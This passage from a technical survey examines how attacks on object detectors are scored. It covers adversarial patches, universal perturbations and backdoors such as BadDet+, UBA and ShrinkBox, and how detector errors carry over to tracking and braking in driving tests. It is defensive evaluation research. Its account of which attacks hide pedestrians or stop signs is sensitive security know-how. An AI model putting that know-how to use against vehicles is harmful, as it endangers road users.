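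A detection is certified if the lowest IoU that any box within the guaranteed ranges could have with the ground truth meets the chosen threshold. Suppose the smoothed box fits a 100 × 100 pixel car perfectly and each edge can move by at most 5 pixels. The worst box measures 90 × 90 pixels and has an IoU of 0.81, so the detection is certified at a threshold of 0.5. For a 20 × 20 object with the same ranges, the worst box measures 10 × 10 and has an IoU of 0.25, so the detection is not certified at that threshold.

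The method needs no retraining and works with any detector, but it certifies only small perturbations. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, the certified L2 norm corresponds to a root mean square change of about 0.06 on the 0–255 pixel scale. An L∞ budget of 8 on that scale allows perturbations with an L2 norm about 140 times as large. Raising σ enlarges the certified norm but makes objects harder to detect in the noisy copies. A σ of 0.25 is already about severity 4, at which OWL-ViT kept 38% of its clean mAP and YOLO-World 22%. Raising ε/σ also enlarges the certified norm but requires more extreme percentiles. At a ratio of 4, only about one noisy copy in 32,000 exceeds the upper limit, so estimating that limit would take tens of thousands of detector runs per image.

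### Noise as a control

Gaussian noise is most useful in an attack test as a control. An attack changes the picture in a chosen direction, while noise with the same norm changes it by the same amount in a random direction, so the difference between the two drops in mAP is due to the direction. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser ran a control of this kind when they replaced their optimized patch with random pixels. Mean confidence was 0.901 with the random patch, 0.904 with no patch and 0.189 with the optimized patch, so covering part of the picture did not cause the drop.

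Comparison with random noise of the same size matters most for transfer attacks. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, EBAD with ε = 30 lowered DINO's mAP by 4.5%. Gaussian noise at severity 2 (σ of about 31) lowered OWL-ViT's mAP on COCO by 27% and YOLO-World's by 40%. The detectors and datasets differ, and EBAD may not change every pixel value by the full 30. Still, its perturbation may have harmed DINO no more than random noise of the same size would have, in which case DINO's small drop is no evidence of how well it resists attacks.

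Gaussian noise is not the ideal control for an L∞ attack, because at the same L2 norm its largest change is about five times as big. Other random perturbations match more closely:

| Control | Same L2 norm as the attack | Same L∞ norm | Same spatial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with σ set to the attack's root mean square change | yes | no | no |
| a random +ε or −ε for every value | only if the attack uses the full budget everywhere | yes | no |
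| the attack's own changes, shuffled between pixels | yes | yes | no |
| the attack's own changes, mirrored left to right | yes | yes | mirrored |

If the system resizes the image after the perturbation is added, the perturbation's spatial pattern affects how much of it is lost. A mirrored perturbation loses about as much as the original, though it may keep some adversarial effect on symmetrical objects. For any control, the norm should match that of the adversarial perturbation after clipping and at the detector's input resolution.

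If the attack and the control lower mAP by the same amount, the attack found no direction more harmful than a random one. The search may have been too weak, or the perturbation may not have transferred. If a random control within the attack's budget lowers mAP more than the attack does, the search has certainly failed, because it missed a stronger perturbation that was available to it. The tester should then repair the attack before drawing any conclusion about the detector.

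## When does a drop count as a successful attack?

Whether a drop counts as a successful attack depends on the paper's definition, and definitions differ so much that the same output can be a complete success in one paper and a failure in another. Attack papers often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of objects or images on which the attack worked. To interpret an ASR, it helps to know how the paper defines success and which objects or images it includes in the total.

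### One image, five verdicts

The most common definition borrows the matching rule behind mAP. As *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* states it, an attack on an object succeeds if the object's box falls below an IoU of 0.5 with its reference box or if its class changes. The rate over a test set is then

ASR = 1 − (objects that still have a correct box) / (all reference objects)

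Some attacks, such as EBAD, aim for a particular wrong label. Such an attack can count as successful on an object if a box with the attacker's label covers it. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for this. With a cut-off of 0.3, a box well off the object would also count.

Other attacks try to leave no box at all. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked Faster R-CNN with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. They used two existing measures:

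image-level blind degree = (images with at least one box above the confidence threshold) / (all images)

instance-level blind degree = (boxes above the confidence threshold) / (all images)

Lower values mean a stronger attack, the reverse of an ASR. Their confidence threshold was 0.7.

*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes documents in which IBM records how a team built and tested an AI model. The sample document, for an SSD detector, reports detection stability under attack, which is the share of images on which the detector returns at least as many boxes after the attack as before.

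Suppose a detector correctly finds a person, a car and a dog in a photograph, all with scores above 0.7. An attacker then perturbs the image to make the detector label objects as trucks. The person's box shrinks to the upper body (IoU 0.40, score 0.85). The car's box still fits but is now labeled "truck" (score 0.80). The dog's box disappears, and a box labeled "chair" appears on empty pavement (score 0.75).

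| Definition of success | Verdict on this image |
|---|---|
| IoU below 0.5 or a changed class | 3 of 3 objects |
| the attacker's label on the object, IoU at least 0.5 | 1 of 3 (the car) |
| no box left on the object | 1 of 3 (the dog) |
| blind degree | no effect: at least one box remains, and there are three boxes before and after |
| detection stability | no effect: three boxes before and after |

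The last two measures count boxes without checking their positions or labels, so the false chair detection offsets the missing dog. ShiftAttack's rule requires a misplaced box with the right label, so it would also give 1 of 3, this time for the person.

In one of Richards and colleagues' noisy images, a teddy bear becomes a "dog" and the person next to it keeps the right label. Detection stability is 1 because there are two boxes both before and after the noise is added, so they add two other scores. Set stability compares the sets of labels, and it is 0.33 because only one of the three distinct labels appears in both sets. Bounding box stability compares the areas that the boxes cover, and it is 0.94.

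The same document defines detection stability differently for noise, requiring the number of boxes to stay exactly the same. An image that gains a box therefore counts as unstable under noise but stable under attack, so the noise and attack curves for this detector show two different measures with the same name.

### Objects the detector had already missed

An attack's success rate should cover only objects that the detector found on the clean image. Suppose a test set has 100 annotated objects and the detector finds 60 of them on the clean images. An attack that hides 30 of those 60 has a success rate of 50%. If the rate is instead calculated over all 100 objects, the 30 still detected give 1 − 30/100, or 70%. By that formula, an attack with no effect has a success rate of 40%, because the detector had already missed 40 objects. The classification success ratio (CSR) from an earlier section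 also divides by all annotated objects, so it has to be compared with its clean value.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* uses the detector's output on the clean image as the reference. Objects the detector already missed then don't count as successful attacks, but its false boxes count as objects, as explained in the section on IoU. Using only annotated objects that the detector found correctly on the clean image as the reference avoids both errors.

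Teli and Oh argue for excluding the detector's own failures. They note that even the best detectors of the time had an AP below 60 on COCO, so many objects that an attack seems to hide may have been missed without it. For each of five categories, they kept only images in which Faster R-CNN detected at least one object of that category. They took the images from the detector's training set, where correct detections are more common, so the results may not hold for new photographs.

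Their filter works on whole images. If the detector finds only two of the five people in a photograph, the photograph stays in the test set with three people already missed. This has little effect on the blind degrees, which count boxes and not misses, but the three missed people would inflate an object-level ASR.

Neither blind degree accounts for how many boxes the detector returned on the clean images. If photographs of people contain four people on average and the attack hides half of them, the instance-level blind degree is 2. If photographs with stop signs contain one sign each and the attack hides none, the value is 1, so people look more resistant than stop signs.

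This may affect the study's main result, a ranking in which people were the most resilient category and stop signs the least as the perturbation's norm increased. The order also changed when Teli and Oh varied the number of passes the attack made over the images instead of the norm, and stop signs ranked second at image level. Only people held the same position, first, in all four rankings.

### mAP near zero with every person detected

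An adversarial patch on a pedestrian can make the detector split the person into several boxes. For example, if one box covers the head and shoulders (40% of the true box) and another covers the legs (45%), neither reaches an IoU of 0.5, so the evaluator records two false positives and one miss. AP for this image is 0 and the ASR is 100%, although the two boxes together cover 85% of the true box.

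*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* shows photographs in which a patch from T-SEA, an earlier attack, lowers mAP to nearly zero, but the detector still draws at least one box on every person. In some photographs it draws several partial boxes on a person, and in others a single box that is too small. The paper argues that a car would still slow down for such boxes, so these cases should not count as successful attacks.

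Its alternative is the practical attack success rate (PASR), which has three steps:

1. A person is successfully attacked if the IoU with every predicted box is exactly 0.
2. An image is successfully attacked if this is true of at least one person in it.
3. PASR is the share of successfully attacked images among those in which the detector found someone before the attack.

The second step reflects the view that one undetected pedestrian is enough for an accident. The paper compared PASR with mAP and ASR for patches from many published attacks. These are some of its results for Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. The three optimized patches were computed on YOLOv2, and P3A is the paper's own attack:

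| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| random pixels | 82.5 | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| AdvTshirt | 62.9 | 36.5% | 44.9% |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P3A | 27.0 | 52.6% | 47.5% |

T-SEA is a much stronger attack than AdvTshirt by mAP. But it barely beats a patch of random pixels by PASR, while AdvTshirt makes someone disappear in almost half the images. AdvTshirt is also slightly ahead by ASR, because ASR, unlike mAP, ignores surplus boxes. The random patch is also the baseline for measuring success, since covering part of each person is enough to hide someone in 23% of the images. The optimization in P3A therefore accounts for about 24 points of its 47.5% PASR.

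P3A's results show that mAP and PASR can rank the same attacks differently. On INRIA, a set of low-resolution photographs of people, P3A patches computed on YOLOv5 lowered the average mAP of seven other detectors to 34.2, while T-SEA patches lowered it to 55.7. P3A was the stronger attack by mAP, but it made people disappear less often, with a PASR of 21.7% against 28.4% for T-SEA.

A patch that targets only the scores can produce such fragments because it suppresses the confident, well-placed boxes, and NMS may then keep worse-fitting ones.

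Targeting only the overlap failed for the opposite reason. In the pilot experiment mentioned in the section on IoU, the person's confidence score stayed high enough for the detector to report the box. The remaining IoU of about 0.6 was also above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the attack failed under mAP50, ASR and PASR. P3A therefore uses an objective that multiplies objectness, class score and IoU, which targets boxes that are both confident and well placed.

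### Where PASR goes wrong

PASR does not check which person a box belongs to. Suppose two pedestrians are walking side by side with slightly overlapping boxes. A patch makes one of them disappear from the output, but her neighbor's box still covers a strip of her. The IoU is 0.02, so she still counts as detected. PASR can therefore miss successful attacks in crowded scenes.

Counting by image has the opposite effect. If ten photographs show five people each and one person disappears from each photograph, the attack has hidden 10 of 50 people, an ASR of 20%, and PASR is 100%. More generally, if each of n people disappears independently with probability p, the chance that the image counts as a success is

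1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one person and 41% for five. PASR can therefore exceed ASR even though its condition for a single person is stricter, as it does in the rows for random pixels and AdvTshirt. PASR values from a quiet road and a busy crossing also aren't comparable unless the number of people per image is similar.

The choice of zero overlap is debatable too. The paper defends it by arguing that even a small box warns the driving system and that braking standards allow no missed pedestrians. But a PASR of 0% does not rule out boxes that are too short, which can make an object seem much farther away, as the section on IoU explained.

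The paper also reports the longest unbroken stretch in which a detector missed a person holding a printed patch, filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. This stretch lasted 69 frames (2.3 seconds) with P3A and between 5 and 12 frames with three older patches. The measure distinguishes a detector that misses every second frame from one that misses the first half of a video, although both have the same miss rate per frame. The test used one pedestrian standing still, so it gives little evidence of how often such a stretch would occur.

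### Hidden objects and double labels

A backdoor attack tampers with a detector's training so that the detector behaves normally until a mark, called the trigger, appears in the image. Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial perturbations, but researchers score both in much the same way and meet the same problems.

Dunnett and colleagues re-examined UBA, a backdoor that should make any object with the trigger disappear. UBA's original evaluation put a trigger on every test object and measured mAP. Dunnett and colleagues measured the same mAP for three COCO detectors, and also the share of objects that no longer had a box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They did the same for their own attack, BadDet+:

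| Detector | UBA: mAP with triggers | UBA: objects hidden | BadDet+: mAP with triggers | BadDet+: objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44% | 0.07 | 98% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 29% | 0.26 | 97% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 98% | 0.86 | 98% |

Under UBA, mAP falls below 5, but Faster R-CNN still detects more than half of the objects and FCOS about 70%. Dunnett and colleagues found duplicate boxes and phantom boxes near the objects, which lower mAP without hiding any objects. They attribute the phantom boxes to UBA's training, which gives the poisoned objects boxes of zero width and height.

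The trigger accounts for only about half of Faster R-CNN's 33-point drop. An ordinary model scored 37.0 on clean images, while the backdoored model scored 20.4 on clean images and 3.75 with the trigger. A fair test of the trigger compares the same model's scores with and without it.

The share of hidden objects is also inexact because it includes objects that still have a box but with the wrong class or a poor fit. The definition also doesn't require that the detector found the object without the trigger, so some of the 44% and 29% may be ordinary misses. Such misses didn't inflate the result in at least one test, on a dataset of traffic signs, where UBA with randomly placed triggers hid 0% of the eligible signs from Faster R-CNN. In the test for hidden objects, only one object at a time has a trigger, while in the mAP test every object has one, and this may account for some of the gap between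 the two results.

For backdoors that change labels, the common ASR counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's label appears on the object. By this measure, the original BadDet attack succeeds on more than 99% of objects for all three COCO detectors. But the correct label often remains too, because NMS usually removes duplicates only within a class. A "car" box and a "truck" box can therefore both remain on the same car.

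Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report the true detection rate (TDR), the share of attacked objects for which the detector still finds the original class:

| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

The two rates together give the share of objects whose label the attack replaced. For BadDet on FCOS, at most 24.1% of objects lost their true label, and at least 99.5 − 75.9 = 23.6% had only the attacker's label. The replacement rate is about 24%, not 99%. The same calculation gives about 55% for Faster R-CNN and 41% for DINO.

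A success rate also depends on the trigger's position and size in the test. Align, another backdoor meant to hide objects, hid 62% of objects from Faster R-CNN when the trigger had the same fixed size as in training, but 38% when its size varied with the object.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack succeeded with the patch in different positions. They trained DETR to label every object "person" when a patch appeared in the top left corner of the image. A 50-pixel patch that replaced the original pixels worked in 87% of cases when it appeared exactly there. Averaged over 169 positions within an 80 × 80 pixel area in that corner, the rate was about 51%. With smaller patches and 144 positions across the whole image, it was about 4%. All three numbers are attack success rates, and a paper that reports only the first doesn't show how often the attack works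 when the patch moves.

### A successful attack that leaves mAP alone

*ShrinkBox* is a backdoor that makes cars look farther away. When a trigger appears on a car, the detector is meant to draw a smaller box, sized as if the car were 5 meters farther away than it is. The label stays correct and no box disappears, so counting misses or checking for a target label would not detect the attack.

The paper reports that mAP hardly changes, but it scores the attacked images against annotations shrunk to match the attack, so the smaller boxes that the backdoor produces count as correct. In one of the paper's examples, the box loses 34% of its area. If the smaller box lies inside the original, their IoU is 0.66. Against the original annotations, mAP50-95 would therefore fall, though mAP50 could stay level.

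To measure success, the paper matches each predicted box to a shrunken reference box with an IoU of at least 0.6. It then compares heights. The attack succeeds at a similarity threshold X if

predicted height < shrunken height + (original height − shrunken height) × (1 − X)

If a car's original box is 100 pixels high and its shrunken box is 80, a predicted height below 90 pixels counts as a success at X = 0.5, meaning the predicted box is closer in height to the shrunken box than to the original. At X = 0.9, the predicted height must be below 82 pixels.

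The paper trained YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and varied the share of manipulated cars. At X = 0.5, YOLOv9m, the largest YOLOv9 version in the study, reached a success rate of 96% with 4% of the eligible training cars manipulated. Larger models learned the backdoor more easily. With 1% of the cars manipulated, the success rate was 87% for YOLOv10m and about 31% for YOLOv10n, the smallest version. A program that estimates distance from the boxes had an average error of 1.67 meters before the attack and 5.51 meters after it.

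mAP does not stay level for the 96% result. According to the paper, the difference between clean and attacked images becomes negligible only when at least 5% of the cars are manipulated. At 1%, AP for cars was 15.3 points lower on attacked images for the smallest YOLOv9 and 6.8 points lower for YOLOv9m. At 10% and 20%, the attack is effective and also hard to see in mAP, because the difference was at most 1.5 points.

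The denominator of this success rate contains only boxes that match a shrunken reference box, so it can leave out failed attacks in which the detector ignored the trigger. If box height is inversely proportional to distance, moving a car from 10 to 15 meters away shrinks its box to two thirds of the height and width, or 44% of the area. If the detector still draws the full box, its IoU with the shrunken box is 0.44, so the two don't match and the failed attack isn't counted. By this estimate, the same can happen for every car closer than about 17 meters, where braking late matters most.

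The paper evaluates the distance error over all 1,701 attacked cars in the validation set. With 10% or 20% of the training cars manipulated, the average error was close to 5 meters or above for every model, about as large as the attack intended. Failures that the success rate leaves out therefore can't have been very common at those manipulation rates.

A box that covers only part of a car counts as a successful attack under ShrinkBox but a failed one under PASR. ShrinkBox's criterion is reasonable if the driving system estimates distance from the size of the box, and PASR's is reasonable if the system only needs to detect that something is there.

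### One stop sign among thousands of objects

A dataset average can also hide an attack that targets few objects. mAP gives each of COCO's 80 classes the same weight. If a detector has an AP of 65 for stop signs and an attack makes it miss every one, mAP falls by 65/80, or about 0.8 points. If the test set contains 75 stop signs and the attacker wants to hide only one, mAP falls by about 0.01 points even if the attack succeeds.

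Teli and Oh's per-category tests avoid the first of these problems, because a result for stop signs is not averaged with those for 79 other classes. Testing an attack on a single sign requires many photographs of that sign, taken from different distances and in different light. The success rate is the share of photographs in which the detector misses the sign after the attack, out of those in which it detected the sign before. mAP over the other objects is still worth reporting, since a small drop shows that the attack left the rest of the output intact and would be hard to notice.

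## Do errors on single images carry over to tracking and driving?

Errors on single images often do not carry over to tracking and driving. Driving software combines detections from many images before it acts, so it can tolerate a high rate of scattered misses. But a long run of consecutive misses can make it lose an object, and a single displaced box can affect it for seconds.

### From boxes to braking

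A car's camera typically captures 20 or 30 frames per second, and the detector processes each one separately. A tracker then links the boxes into tracks, one per object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the most common design. A Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity from noisy measurements and predicts where its box should be in the next frame. The tracker matches these predictions to the new boxes by IoU, then uses each matched box to correct the position and velocity of its track.

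To protect its tracks from detector errors, the tracker creates a track only after it has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes a track only after R frames in a row without a match. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60 for 30 frames per second. With these settings, a false box that appears in one frame never becomes a track, and an object can go undetected for almost two seconds without losing its track.

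Some systems then compare the camera's tracks with LiDAR, radar or a map, a step called sensor fusion. LiDAR can confirm that something is in the road, but it helps little with reading a speed limit. Finally, a planning program chooses a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a disturbance makes the detector miss a car in half of all frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance that such a run occurs within 100 frames is about 4%. A run of 60 is practically impossible, so a tracker with R = 60 will keep the car.

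The same miss rate does much more harm when the car has just come into view. With H = 6, the tracker needs six detections in a row to create a track. On average, this takes 126 frames at a 50% miss rate, or 4.2 seconds at 30 frames per second, and about 9 frames at a 10% miss rate.

When Gaussian noise is drawn afresh for every frame, misses are nearly independent, but strong noise can still cause long runs of them. In the earlier example, the car's confidence averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses it in 27% of frames, and the chance of ten misses in a row is about two in a million. If stronger noise lowers the average to 0.35, the detector misses the car in 97% of frames, and the chance of ten misses in a row rises to 73%.

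Misses caused by an attack are usually not independent. A car at 30 mph moves only 0.45 meters between frames, so a patch on a sign looks nearly the same from one frame to the next. If it hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. An attack that always works beyond 20 meters and never works closer can also have a miss rate of 50%, but all its misses are consecutive. The printed P3A patch hid a pedestrian for 69 frames in a row, long enough that a tracker with R = 60 would have dropped the pedestrian's track.

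### One displaced box

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only removes boxes must succeed in more than 98% of frames to delete a track. With R = 60, the tracker deletes a track after 60 misses in a row, which never happens if the attack fails in one frame out of every 60. This requirement assumes evenly spaced failures. If the misses come in one block, a much lower overall success rate is enough. If they are independent, a given stretch of 60 frames has only a 36% chance of containing no detection, even at a success rate of 98.3%.

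One attack targets the tracker's velocity estimate. It removes the object's box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the new box to the same object, so its filter estimates that the object is moving sideways and keeps predicting that motion after the attack ends.

Suppose one such frame leaves the track of a 100-pixel-wide car 15 pixels off, with a false speed of 15 pixels per frame. If the true box returns in the next frame, the prediction is 30 pixels off and the IoU is 0.54, so the tracker will probably match the two. If the true box stays hidden for two more frames before returning, the prediction is 60 pixels off and the IoU is 0.25, so a tracker that requires 0.3 treats the car as a new object.

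The tracker can keep the old track for up to R frames even though no car is there, and it doesn't start a track for the real car until the detector has found it in H frames in a row. A parked car may therefore seem to pull out into the road for two seconds, or a car ahead may vanish from the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested attacks on object tracking in 20 driving clips, with YOLOv3 as the detector. Attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time. An attack that only removed boxes succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted R frames, the number of frames for which the tracker keeps an object it no longer detects. Three bad frames out of 60 is a miss rate of only 5%, so the attack would look weak on a per-frame measure. However, they chose suitable clips by hand, altered the images digitally, and counted success when the tracker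 lost the object, without testing whether a car would brake or crash.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on driving. They printed stop signs with patches from three published attacks, filmed them from 45 to 4 meters away and recorded how often four detectors missed them in each distance range. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and randomly dropped its stop-sign detections at the measured miss rates.

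In the main test, at 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, although the most successful one, RP₂ against YOLOv2, had an average per-frame success rate of 71.2%. The attacks worked worst near the sign, so the tracker was always following the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 meters to stop. Between 15 and 20 meters from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames under an attack called SIB.

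Much of the 71.2% success rate was not caused by the attack. YOLOv2 never detected the unmodified sign beyond 20 meters, yet those five distance ranges are included in the average as complete successes. By the same calculation, the unmodified sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%. The attack reduced the average detection rate from 33.6% to 28.8%, a relative drop of 14%.

The result of no violations also depends on the braking and tracker settings. A car braking at 6.0 m/s² needs about 20 meters to stop from 35 mph. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it needs 36 meters and must react to the sign earlier, when the attack works better. With the gentler braking, an attack on YOLOv5 called FTE caused violations in 20% of runs with a tracker that deleted tracks after six missed frames, and in 50% with one that deleted them after five. Published patches on a pedestrian's T-shirt caused collisions in an average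 of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds.

The simulation may also understate the danger because it drops detections independently within each distance range. Between 15 and 20 meters, RP₂ hid the sign in 65.4% of frames. At 25 mph and 20 frames per second, the car covers those 5 meters in about nine frames, so the detector misses the sign in about six of them. Six misses in a row would delete a track at R = 6, but if misses are independent, any given six frames are all misses only 8% of the time.

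### Which misses predicted a violation

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, and to weight sign sizes by how often the camera sees them on a real approach. These are the results for RP₂ on YOLOv2 at 25 mph:

| Version of the attack | Success per frame, all distances | Success per frame, distances that matter for braking | Violations |
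|---|---|---|---|
| original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| realistic mix of sign sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| limited to relevant distances | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

The attack's average success rate over all distances rose by only three points between the first two versions, while the violation rate rose from 0% to 90%. Ranking attacks on different detectors by this average also gives the wrong order. The improved attack on YOLOv5 had an average success rate of 62.3%, lower than that of the original RP₂, but it caused violations in every run at 35 mph.

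With the same patch, violations occurred in no runs at 25 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. A faster car must start braking farther from the sign, where this patch works better. A single success rate per patch therefore cannot predict the outcome, even if it is measured only at the relevant distances.

The miss rate in the last 5 meters before the car has to brake is a better guide. The results for the three stop-sign attacks in their original and changed versions sort as follows, with ten runs behind each violation rate:

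| Miss rate just before the braking distance | Number of results | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| below 13% | 12 | 0% in every case |
| 13% to 43% | 7 | 0% to 40% |
| above 47% | 6 | 80% to 100% |

Some of this relationship is built in, because the simulation drops detections at these miss rates. The simulation does show how much the distance at which a detector fails matters. The study did not test whether a drop in confidence or mean IoU predicts violations.

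### Commercial cars with sign memory

Tests on real cars gave mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). To protect the manufacturers, they did not say which four.

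Researchers reproduced three attacks designed to hide signs, computed each on two public detectors, and tested them on the sign types that each car recognizes, for a total of 30 combinations. Only two combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the attacks to other models. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

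One reason may be that three of the four cars store a sign's type and location once they have detected it. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker would usually drop an undetected object within about three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ, then

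hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × ... × fₘ

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × ... × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, it hides an object in all five 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one 97% of the time. The average success rate over frames is 50% in both cases.

For white-box attacks on printed stop signs, this calculation lowers RP₂'s success at hiding the sign from 56.8% to 6.6%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's attack for making false signs appear succeeds only about a third as often per frame as its hiding attack, but its success reaches 87.6% with sign memory. These numbers are estimates because the formula assumes that stretches are independent and treats the average success per frame as the chance of hiding the sign for a whole stretch.

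Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. The two successful attacks fooled the same car, which did have sign memory, so they must have hidden the sign for practically the whole approach. That would be very unlikely if misses were independent from frame to frame.

The cars also drove at only 5 mph, on a parking roof in sunny weather. Covering 30 meters takes about 13 seconds at 5 mph and 2.7 seconds at 25 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack hides the sign 90% of the time in each second, the attack succeeds 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. The low success rate may therefore not hold at normal driving speeds.

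### Distance, angle and weather

The tests of stop signs cover few conditions. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the driving simulator CARLA to render the same objects under many conditions, with and without attack patterns. The first version tested 20 physical attacks on 48 detectors, and a later version covers 23 attacks. Each attack is tested on 7,200 images, one for each combination of ten kinds of weather, five distances, eight directions around the object, two camera heights, three locations and three objects. The camera positions and lighting are the same for every attack.

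PADetBench defines attack success as the relative drop in a detector's score, usually recall. Success rates for attacks on cars ranged from below 20% to above 70%. Most attacks on people had success rates below 20%, and some rates were negative because the detector found people more easily with the attack pattern than without it.

The results were sensitive to distance, viewing angle and weather. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant objects, several attacks became markedly more effective against YOLOv7. They suggest that flat patches on people work only under particular viewing conditions, whereas the patterns for cars account for the car's three-dimensional shape. An average over all conditions can therefore hide an attack that works well at short range in clear weather.

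The benchmark also includes cars with random noise on their surface. This noise lowered the ATSS detector's mAP50 from 83.0 to 47.7. Five of the eight attack patterns lowered it less than the noise did, so their drops are not evidence that the optimization helped.

PADetBench scores each image separately and has no tracker or planner, so it can show the conditions under which a detector fails but not whether the failures would last long enough to keep a car from braking in time.

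### Driving tests in 2026

Recent work increasingly measures what the car does. *AdROD* (2026) puts a stop sign with one of the improved patches from the 2023 study into CARLA and tests whether a defended car stops in time. One version of its defense flags an attack only after the tracked sign has been missing for several frames. Waiting for more frames guards against false alarms but leaves less distance to stop, especially at high speed. At 20 frames per second, a car travels 5.6 meters during a ten-frame wait at 25 mph and 7.8 meters at 35 mph.

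*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that detector scores fall steadily as the perturbation budget grows, and that PGD makes the detector miss vehicles and traffic lights entirely at larger budgets. Its driving test disturbs the network connection instead of the images, so it cannot show how large a drop in detector scores makes the car run a stop sign.

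*AD²* (2026) attacks end-to-end driving systems, which learn to turn camera images directly into driving decisions. Such a system may not output boxes, in which case IoU, confidence and mAP do not apply. The paper instead reports how often the car collided or ran a red light or stop sign, and how much of the route it completed.
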